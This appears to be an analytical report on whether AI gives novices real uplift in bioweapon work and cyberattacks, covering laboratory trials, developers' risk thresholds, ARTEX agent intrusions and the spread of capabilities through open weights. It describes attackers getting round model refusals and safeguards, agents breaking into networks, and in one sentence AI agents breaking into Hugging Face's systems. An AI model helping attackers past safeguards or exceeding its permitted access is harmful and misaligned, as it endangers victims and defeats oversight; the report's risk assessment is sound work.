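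Biology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 27% of the AI group, or about 21 people, to finish. Only four of the 77 did, so the true rate under these conditions is unlikely to be above 13%. A fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect that matters for safety, is also outside the interval. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not enable even one in five novices to finish this work in eight weeks, though it is poor evidence that the models gave no help.

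Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the core sequence as a whole, they estimated that AI makes success 1.32 times as likely. Because they chose this analysis after the trial, it deserves less trust than the primary endpoint. Still, the people with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, which is more consistent with a modest benefit than with no benefit.

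### Why the results differ

AI probably helped more with the questions in the computer-based study than with the bench work in the laboratory trial. Low statistical power can't account for the whole gap between the two results, because their ranges barely overlap. The lower end for the computer-based study is an accuracy gain of about 2.4 times, and the upper end of the pooled estimate for the laboratory is 2.6.

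Tacit knowledge seems to explain only part of these results. Both groups in the Hong trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and a video can show how healthy cells look or how to hold an instrument. When the Los Alamos team tried a version of ChatGPT with video and sound, it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The team had fewer such problems with o1, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. Yet in the Hong trial, growing cells, which experts had expected to depend heavily on tacit skill, was the easiest of the core tasks, even for people without AI. DNA assembly went much worse, partly because models often made mistakes in information a model is expected to provide, such as which sequences and materials to use. People with AI submitted their first orders sooner but were no more likely to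 order the right things.

The form of the questions matters too. Specialists write benchmark questions in precise terms and include the relevant facts, but a beginner whose cells have died may not know which facts to mention. In the Hong trial, AI users' belief that the models were helping them fell between the second week and the eighth, while the belief that a model would have helped rose among people without AI.

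Hong and colleagues also suspect that participants prompted the models poorly. Four in ten of the AI users never uploaded a picture, although a model might have diagnosed a problem from a photograph. But people who used the models more or uploaded more pictures did no better at growing cells. How well people prompt may matter more than how often, or the people who were struggling may have asked the most, which would hide a real benefit.

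The trial may also have been easier than a real attack. Participants had a stocked laboratory, the researchers had simplified some of the work, and nobody had to join the separate tasks into one project. On the other hand, the rules forbade participants to work more than four hours a day, study at home or ask other people for help, and an attacker could do all three. *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by one of the trial's senior authors and published by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

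Amazon's result also does not fit the simple pattern of AI helping on paper but failing in the lab. One difference is that a benchmark question has a single answer that a model may know, while an attack plan has many parts, each of which specialists score for accuracy and completeness. A good answer to one part does little to improve the others. The strict rule may also explain some of the difference.

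All the laboratory evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the Hong trial was under way. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and finding staff who could run it was a bigger obstacle than the money. METR proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker benchmark tests still predict anything. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using a model from 2026.

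Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a larger effect, a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial, with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They apparently think an epidemic depends on much more than laboratory success.

### What developers have concluded about their own models

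In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its most capable models as "High" risk in biology and chemistry, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It acknowledged in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, and called the rating a precaution. It used almost the same words in its *GPT-5* system card that August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), the accompanying safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review. OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it was investing in laboratory studies with novices but putting protections in place without waiting for them.

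The models in the Hong trial included Claude Opus 4, which was available from the start, and GPT-5, which was available only for the last weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025. The trial covered two of the models that had prompted the precautions, and it found no significant benefit on its main measure. This doesn't show that the precautions were a mistake, because the trial could not rule out a doubling, and filters of this kind take months to build, so a company that waits for a clear result will be late. METR draws the same practical conclusion.

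Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 rested partly on trials with people. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model covers uplift trials, expert testing and several automated tests, and says that the company could not rule out a level of uplift that called for the stronger protections. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of the trials. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources and a version of Claude without safeguards. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute listed no such trial for the other six developers it compared in July 2025, though OpenAI had earlier run its study with GPT-4. Anthropic's trial was about as small as the Los Alamos pilot, and it tested planning rather than laboratory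 work.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of its policy, describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

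CB-1 is the threshold closest to the worry about novices, but no published laboratory trial shows that novices can do what it describes. According to the summary, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably crossed it because the model offers specific, usable information that saves even experts substantial time. That is a reasonable ground for precaution, but saving experts time is different from enabling a beginner to succeed. Anthropic considers the help that Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, gives to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons to be limited, with some uncertainty.

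Trials on novel weapons mostly involve experts. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote plans that graders marked out of 1. The plans scored 0.64 on average with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, and none was fully workable. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's system card from June 2026, also covers the more capable Mythos 5. It says that Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2 but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also says that without safeguards Mythos 5 can significantly help well-resourced attackers.

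Whether such help crosses the CB-2 threshold depends on the wording, which Anthropic changed in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to refer to helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. It now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet. A model that gave such a team substantial help without replacing the specialists might have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the evidence for a later model, reports that Anthropic again judged that its model had not crossed the threshold, after several tests with people and several automated ones. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers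 knew of dated from May 2026.

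## What recorded cyberattacks show about unskilled attackers

Biology researchers have to test novices on harmless stand-in tasks, but in cybersecurity, criminals already use AI against real victims. A few have left detailed records of what they asked for and what they got. These records are more realistic than a trial, but they have no control group, so we can't tell from them what the same attacker could have done without AI.

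### ARTEX from July to November 2026

Some of the fullest records concern ARTEX, the free harness for breaking into networks. Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á* reports that its developer put it on GitHub on 26 July 2026. Attackers have used it since at least August, according to the FBI's notice of 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). In some intrusions, attackers took less than three hours to go from picking a target to gaining privileged access, which is roughly an administrator's powers over a system.

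The thefts from South Korean banks brought ARTEX to public attention. According to CrowdStrike's 7 October report, summarised in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026), the attacker used ARTEX mainly to find weak points and break into particular services. The attacker entered one bank through a service that let financial brokers check on loan applications, and another through a system that employees used on their phones. The FBI considers ARTEX especially good at finding ways in through secondary systems like these, which companies guard less carefully than their main applications.

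According to the FBI, the attackers took the data of about 67,000 people. Two banks reported nearly all of them, with about 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank and about 25,000 at Shinhan Bank. According to The Business Times, Kookmin Bank reported only 119, and at least nine banks had disclosed attacks or been named as targets in local media. CrowdStrike could not confirm how many organisations its suspect had attacked. If one person attacked most of the nine banks, that person took far more people's data from two of them than from the others.

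The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's report. It is hard to count the people who still use copies of it. The FBI cites over 1,600 consoles, the web pages for controlling the tool, that anyone could find online in early November. The security firm Check Point counted 1,608, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). Censys, which scans the internet, found 1,465, but about 650 of these were in two blocks of identically configured machines, leaving roughly 815 installations that look separate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026).

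Some of these consoles may belong to authorized security testers, as a Censys researcher points out in UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online*. Scans also can't find other consoles that sit behind firewalls. We therefore can't infer the number of criminals, let alone novices, from the number of consoles.

### The attack on ConnectWise's customers

A larger campaign hit customers of ConnectWise, an American company whose software backs up other organisations' email and files. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes it to a group aligned with the Chinese state, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940. The attackers had stolen a credential that ConnectWise's software used to sign in to customers' accounts.

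The FBI says the attack enabled access to more than 2,250 tenants, which are organisations' separate accounts in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft described only attempts to sign in to that many tenants, and cautioned that even a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean the attackers saw or took any data. Both statements appear in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026).

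Huntress, a security firm, confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026). ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* reports that Huntress later found activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 tenants, with successful sign-ins at over 300 of them. Huntress monitors accounts for its own customers, so the full total may be higher. ConnectWise can't see into its customers' accounts and could not say which ones the attackers had entered. The public evidence supports a few hundred actual entries, so the FBI may have meant that the stolen credential could have opened all 2,250.

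Sources also disagree about which activity reached 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, the most striking sign of speed. Microsoft's summary links that rate to the 2,250 tenants, but Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* gives it as the peak rate for a separate round of password guessing against 327 accounts at eight organisations. All of the more than 151,000 guesses in that round failed.

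The attackers used the stolen credential to get into the ConnectWise customers' accounts. They went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, apparently using a script to work down a list. Hackers could write such scripts long before language models existed. Microsoft believes the AI agents sped up the scanning and the abuse of the stolen credentials, and they probably did, but the number of tenants is a poor measure of how much the agents helped.

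### How skilled the attackers were

Nobody has confirmed who the bank attacker is, and the evidence about their skill is conflicting. The attacker used AI alongside what CrowdStrike calls "traditional offensive capabilities", switched between several models, and kept a document in Chinese instructing a model how to conduct penetration tests. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that in one session the attacker asked Claude to draft a security researcher's résumé that included a university education. If the résumé was accurate, its owner had studied at university and at least hoped to work in security.

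Other clues suggest inexperience. The attacker left prompts, session histories and settings publicly readable online. This material had been exposed since mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike's report, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026). The attacker also asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data, which an established data thief would probably have known. But experts can be careless too, and a skilled intruder may never have had to find a buyer. The clues fit a person with some training who was new to this kind of crime better than a complete beginner.

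Several other known users of ARTEX were already skilled. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used it "to accelerate their existing workflows". One of them, Storm-0940, has been active since 2021. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes how another, the criminal group Storm-3358, used ARTEX against the financial sector in October. CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda, a group linked to China, had used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). These cases show how useful a free tool can be to professionals, but they are not evidence that it turns beginners into attackers.

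Check Point's researchers got closer to that question when they found ten consoles whose owners had left the entire database open. They could read what each operator had typed and what the agents had done in response. Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) describes three of the campaigns they reconstructed:

| Aim | Targets | Time | What the agents found | What was of use |
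|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for signing iPhone apps | 10 sites | about 2 weeks | over 300 certificates | 3 certificates |
| Logins for a Chinese mobile game | 13 sites | about 5 days | over 190,000 sets of login details | about 6,000 (estimate from a sample) |
| Cryptocurrency | 292 targets | 4 days | 230 security findings | no money |

The operators did very little themselves. In the certificate campaign, the operator mostly asked how the work was going and which target was closest to being breached. In the cryptocurrency campaign, the agents produced about 400,000 messages with almost no instruction after the initial goals. This is good evidence that a break-in can take little skill once the tool is running.

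These attacks are weaker evidence about novices, because a skilled hacker can leave the work to agents as easily as a beginner can. The operators also had to install the software, connect it to a model and choose targets. One of them knew that certificates for signing iPhone apps were valuable and that unofficial app distributors would have them. A person can know that without being able to hack, but an angry teenager who downloads ARTEX may not.

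Access also did not reliably lead to profit. The certificate campaign cost $700 to $1,500 in model fees, or roughly $230 to $500 for each working certificate. In the cryptocurrency campaign, the agents sometimes mistook a normal server reply for a successful theft. A beginner would have trouble catching that mistake, much as novices in the biology studies were often certain of wrong answers. An experienced thief might have made money from some of the 230 findings, or realized early that none of them would make money.

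### Cases before ARTEX

In March 2026, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) still described attackers' use of AI agents as early experiments. The company had not yet seen large-scale use and thought that the agents' unreliability and the risks of using them were holding attackers back. In one large case that had already ended by then, a single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 and reached tax records, patient files and electoral systems.

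Two accounts of the Mexican case agree on its scale but differ on the operator's role. Express Computer's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026), which draws on Check Point's research, describes AI as the core of the attack. One commercial system handled the break-ins and ran over 5,000 commands, while another processed the stolen data and sent instructions back to the first. The article says the two systems did thinking that would once have required a skilled team.

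*Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), emphasizes the human operator's role. It describes a "single capable operator" who directed every stage of the intrusion and used AI to work faster and across hundreds of servers. Claude at first refused to help, but the operator got around the refusal and was attacking live systems 40 minutes later. Both accounts could be right, since a capable person with two AI systems may be able to do a team's work. That would be a large uplift for someone who was not a novice.

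CSIS makes a similar point about an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. An AI agent reportedly carried out most of the tasks, but the people running the campaign were probably working for the Chinese state.

North Korea's remote workers are a closer example of the novices people worry about. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Koreans had used its Claude Code tool to get jobs at large American technology companies. Lee's *North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake military ID* reports that Claude helped them invent identities, pass coding tests and do the technical work once hired. According to CSIS, such workers use AI coding assistants to hold three or four jobs at once. A model that can pass the test and do the job can replace much of a programmer's training. However, these workers belonged to an organised scheme and, unlike isolated beginners,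 could rely on other people for the parts a model could not do.

People who lack both skill and an organisation seem to have done worse, at least with the tools that CSIS examined. Xanthorox AI, a service sold to criminals, offers malicious code with instructions for as little as $300, but the output of such tools often contains serious errors that less skilled buyers frequently can't recognise. Two families of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, share encryption flaws because both came from templates produced by one criminal AI tool.

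A finished product may suit beginners better than a model that writes code. Express Computer describes EvilTokens, a service whose makers choose the model, deal with its safeguards and deliver deceptive emails ready to send, so the buyer never has to judge whether code works. Script kiddies relied on skilled programmers in the same way, but for single programs, while a harness such as ARTEX supplies whole attacks.

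CSIS, citing CrowdStrike, argues that AI most helps attackers with moderate resources, such as criminal gangs and states like North Korea. They know enough to check what a model gives them but used to lack the people to attack quickly and on a large scale. Top-level spies gain less because they could already do most of this. Beginners also gain less, since they miss the model's errors. This agrees with Murray and colleagues' estimate that AI does not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones. But this explanation will weaken as models make fewer errors or learn to catch their own, because beginners' inability to check the output will matter less.

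### Efficiency or new capability

CSIS argues that AI has made cybercrime more efficient but not more inventive. It cites CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025, but notes that most of these attacks relied on existing methods. Ransomware, stolen passwords and deceptive emails are older than language models. The ARTEX attacks largely fit this description. According to UA.News, many exploited weak or already known passwords and accounts that lacked a second login check. Companies have known how to fix both problems for years.

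Lotem Finkelstein, a vice-president at Check Point's research arm, says the expertise barrier between capable attackers and everyone else "is disappearing" (Help Net Security, *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in*, 2026).

These views conflict less than they seem to, because CSIS is mostly discussing techniques, while Finkelstein is discussing who can use them. An old technique can give a new capability to someone who could never use it before, or to an expert if it used to take more hours than one person has. The Mexican operator may have understood everything the models did and still have been unable to do it alone at nine agencies in two months.

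Harm doesn't depend on novelty either. Suppose an attacker makes 10 attempts a year and succeeds in 20% of them:

10 attempts × 20% = 2 break-ins

Now suppose the attacker gets a tool that is ten times as fast but only half as reliable:

100 attempts × 10% = 10 break-ins

If each break-in does as much damage as before, total harm rises fivefold, even though the attacks use no new technique and the tool is less skilled than its user. Faster attacks also leave defenders less time to react. A three-hour attack that starts at five in the morning will be over before the security staff of many small companies arrive at work.

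But each break-in may do less damage than before. A tool that tries everything will often find things of little value, such as the game logins, about 97% of which no longer worked. Attackers using the same tool will also tend to find the same weak systems, so ten times as many attempts won't produce ten times as many victims. Attempts may become even cheaper, however. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon detected a campaign whose operators stole access keys to AI models and used them to pay for the search for more keys.

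The CSIS essay's description of autonomous AI attacks as "largely aspirational" was out of date by that autumn, when agents were finding weaknesses and breaking into systems for days at a time while their operators did little more than check on progress. The essay also does not mention ARTEX. Its caution was more accurate about making money than about gaining access, since the cryptocurrency agents got into databases but their operator earned nothing.

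If AI mostly saves time, existing attackers will attack more often, and the record contains many such cases. If it mostly replaces skill, people who lacked the skill to attack will start. The Check Point consoles make that plausible, but no case described here has an identified attacker who clearly had no relevant skill, acted alone and did serious damage.

### Gaps in the record

Much of what the public knows about these attacks comes from companies that sell protection against them and so have a reason to make attackers sound formidable. Microsoft published its long analysis of ARTEX on 25 November 2026. Four days later, *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) presented one of the company's own products as a way to respond. But Check Point also reported a campaign that earned nothing, and Microsoft reported 151,000 failed logins. These details deserve more trust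 than general statements that the barriers to cyberattacks are vanishing, because they work against the companies' interest.

Companies also leave out details that outsiders need to judge how serious an attack was. Microsoft reported that Storm-3358 had targeted financial firms, mostly in South-East Asia, but did not name the victims or give the number of successful break-ins or the losses, as Kiến Thức points out. Readers therefore can't tell whether the group emptied accounts or only scanned a few websites.

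Most failed attempts leave no public record. Someone who installs ARTEX, gets nowhere and gives up creates no victim and no report, so the published cases make attackers look more successful than they are. The consoles Check Point read partly correct for this because they also recorded failures. But Check Point could read only ten of more than 1,600 live consoles, and only because their owners had misconfigured them.

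Careless attackers are overrepresented elsewhere too. CrowdStrike learned much of what it knows about the bank attacker from folders left open to the internet, and researchers reconstructed the Mexican case from material on the attacker's servers. The FBI says ARTEX generates a lot of conspicuous traffic, so investigators are most likely to recognise people who make no effort to hide it. If careless people also tend to be less skilled, novices make up a larger share of the known cases than of all cases. Skilled users who covered their tracks would be missing from the record, or would appear as ordinary hackers with no sign of AI.

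CSIS observes that AI makes different people's code look alike and removes the traces of a writer's native language, which makes attackers harder to identify. These effects must also make attackers' skill harder to judge. Clean code used to suggest a competent programmer, and a long list of victims used to suggest a team, but one person with a good AI harness can now produce both.

Even a complete list of successful attacks would not give a novice's chance of success, because that also requires knowing how many novices tried. Suppose that 400 of the 815 separate-looking ARTEX installations belong to attackers, that 300 of those attackers are beginners, and that 20 of the 400 have done serious damage, for an overall success rate of 5%. If all 20 were professionals, the rate among beginners would be zero. If 10 of the 20 were beginners, it would be about 3%, which would be a serious problem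 with a free tool and thousands of new users. The public record is consistent with both rates.

A randomised trial can separate these possibilities. Researchers would give beginners and professionals a practice network to attack, with half of each group using a harness and the other half using only ordinary tools. Cybersecurity suits such trials better than biology does, because a practice network can closely resemble a real one and nobody has to handle anything dangerous. For a tool like ARTEX, the most informative part of the trial may be an AI-only condition like Vaccaro and colleagues'. If an expert's supervision adds little to what the agents achieve from a one-line goal, experience will matter mainly for choosing victims and selling what the agents steal.

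## How a capability spreads from a few developers to anyone

The people who used ARTEX connected it to AI models that companies had already built, some of them free to download, so they didn't have to train their own. A capability that starts with one developer can reach such people in several ways. Rivals may match it, training may get cheaper, or another developer may train a model on the original model's answers. The first developer may publish the model's weights, a thief may take them, or someone may sell or steal an account. Who gains the capability and whether anyone can take it back depend on how it spreads.

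Rivals are often the first to catch up, and they can do so without copying anything. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Anthropic employees Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, calls it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) on its own from start to finish. Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that GPT-5.5 scored 41% on a test of building exploits and Mythos Preview scored 57%. GPT-5.5 did at least as well as Mythos Preview on a set of hacking puzzles.

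When a rival catches up, the capability spreads to another large company and its customers. Either company can still withdraw its model or close accounts, but if only one does, customers can go to the other.

### Cheaper training

Even if the leading developers shared nothing, others would probably reach the same capability later, because training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) attributes the falling cost to newer chips, which do more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms, which need fewer calculations to reach the same performance. Both raise compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets per dollar spent on computing power for training.

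Better efficiency makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more people and companies can reach it (the access effect). It also lets everyone, including the leading developers, get higher performance from the same budget (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three groups: large investors who try to build the most capable models, companies that have substantial budgets but don't try to lead, and individuals or academics who can spend little. The large investors are the first to discover a dangerous capability. Later the other companies can afford to train a model that has it, and eventually individuals can too. By then the large investors have more advanced models, so they can stay ahead. They lose this advantage only where better performance stops being useful. For instance, programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early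 2000s, so there was little left to gain from a bigger budget.

A simple formula describes the access effect:

cost after t years = initial cost ÷ r^t

Here r is the factor by which the cost falls each year. For a model that costs $100 million to train at the start:

| Years | Cost if r = 3 | Cost if r = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $17 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $2.8 million |
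| 3 | $3.7 million | $463,000 |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $77,000 |

A start-up or a rich criminal group could pay $1.2 million, and $77,000 is about the price of an expensive car. The same arithmetic gives the performance effect. If r is 3, a developer that still spends $100 million after four years gets a model that would have cost $8.1 billion at the start.

Estimates of r, the factor by which cost falls each year, are rough. We can calculate it from past falls in cost cited by Pilz and colleagues. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which makes r about 3.8. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which makes r about 3.2. Studies of chips and of image-classification algorithms, taken together, suggest a value between 2.4 and 3.6, depending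 on the period. Most of this evidence is about image classifiers, and all of it is older than today's frontier models.

Estimates of r from newer models are less consistent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates the computation used to train many models. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scored higher than the original GPT-4, from March 2023, with less than a sixth of the computation. If we also allow for cheaper chips, r comes to about 4. But Alibaba's Qwen3 scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about a seventh of the computation and only five months later, which would make r more than 100. That isn't credible as a general rate, because comparing two models mixes real gains in efficiency with other differences, such as how sparingly the first developer used computation and how closely the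 second tuned its model to the tests.

Most of these figures are closer to 3 than to 6, but they don't rule out 6. The cost of a $100 million model would take over six years to fall to $100,000 if r is 3, but less than four if r is 6.

The formula also leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. Pilz and colleagues point out that training a large model also takes talented researchers, and that leaders may keep their best methods secret, which would slow everyone else down. But some potentially dangerous capabilities were never expensive. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-3, and similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon. Governments can restrict chip sales, but developers would still know any cheaper methods that had already been made public.

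### Copying a finished model

A developer can save much of the work of building a model by training it on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that many people believe Chinese companies owe much of their recent progress to distillation, though several of them deny this. In July 2026, less than a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation and hinted at sanctions, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Companies whose models others copy complain that the copiers broke their terms of service, because it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights.

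Distillation helps developers that have their own chips and engineers. Novices gain the capability only if those developers release the models they build. The company whose model was distilled can close the accounts that collected the answers, and it can make answers less useful for training, for instance by hiding the model's reasoning. It can't get back answers that someone has already saved, or withdraw a model trained on them.

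Releasing a model's weights openly spreads a capability to the most people at once. Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, had published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model by September 2026. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits on its own. If they are right, an ability that Anthropic had reserved for selected defenders was available about five months later to anyone with suitable hardware. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI had also found that an earlier version, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

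Open release also helps defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, whose website distributes AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. @IT adds that Hugging Face had first asked hosted frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the request. Developers now tend to wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, more often for commercial reasons than for safety reviews. This delays the spread of a capability, but publication still can't be undone.

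A thief who copies the weights of a hosted model can use it as freely as someone who downloads an open one, and the company can't retrieve the copy even if it fixes the security flaw. At first only the thief has the weights. A foreign intelligence service would have good reason to keep them to itself, but a criminal might sell them or post them online, and then the theft would have the same effect as an open release.

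Stolen and resold accounts are the easiest to deal with. The model stays on the company's servers, its safeguards still apply, and the company can close the account once it notices the misuse. But the attacker may get another account, and an attacker using a stolen one looks like a legitimate customer. A trusted defender's account would be especially valuable to an attacker if the company had relaxed the safeguards for it.

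### Why nobody can control a downloaded model

When someone downloads a model, filters, monitoring and account checks stay on the company's servers. Refusal training comes with the weights, but *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, says that anyone who has the weights can often reverse it easily.

Many users won't need much effort to get past some models' safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests that were openly malicious, but none of ten tasks that involved building exploits without a stated malicious purpose. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's models with their safeguards on.

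Recalling an open-weight model fails because its developer doesn't know who has copies and can't make them delete those copies. Car owners bring in cars with faulty brakes to avoid a crash, but someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to give it up. Deleting the official download page or releasing a safer version doesn't remove existing copies, and copies of ARTEX remained after its withdrawal. Companies that host open-weight models can stop offering a dangerous one, but this would hinder only people who can't run it on their own hardware.

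### How far open-weight models lag behind

The capability lag is the time between a frontier model first showing a capability and an open-weight model matching it. In May 2026, Epoch AI put it at four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and generously counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

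Open models may be more than six months behind. Epoch AI notes that they tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post adds that private tests may overstate it, because the people who run them often use open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run the models badly.

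A general score may also be a poor guide to a particular danger. In July 2026, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking and found them four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. One of the two kinds of test it used consisted of 70 separate tasks, from some that a technically minded non-specialist could do to others that need a decade of experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it.

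In the other test, models had to attack simulated computer networks from start to finish. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model at hacking. The range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro.

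Other estimates are similar. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a model released four months earlier, and about as capable overall as one released six months earlier. Lyptus Research put the lag on hacking tasks at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Past lags may not reliably predict how soon open models will match the next large advance. AISI compared the two open models with hosted models released up to February 2026, before the jump in capability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. In CAISI's exploit-building test, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview.

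By October, GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open model on Epoch's separate index of hacking ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If he is counting back from GLM-5.3's release, in mid-September at the latest, those models predate Mythos Preview. His estimate need not contradict Fasano and colleagues, because a model can share one striking ability with a stronger model and still do worse overall.

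*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest general figures, from 3 December, using a different index. On that date, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a hosted model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open model was released. Measuring the lag on release day therefore makes open models look closer to hosted ones than they are on most days. Epoch's day-by-day average avoids this problem.

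The lag may grow. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware suggested that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States restricts their developers' access to rented chips and American companies make distillation harder. But a few weeks later, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was about three months.

### What still limits a novice

A novice who downloads a leading open model may be unable to run it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, and Kimi K3 is too large to realistically run at home, according to @IT. Smaller models catch up later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists Epoch's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Until then, novices can pay a company to host the larger model, but the company may monitor what they do.

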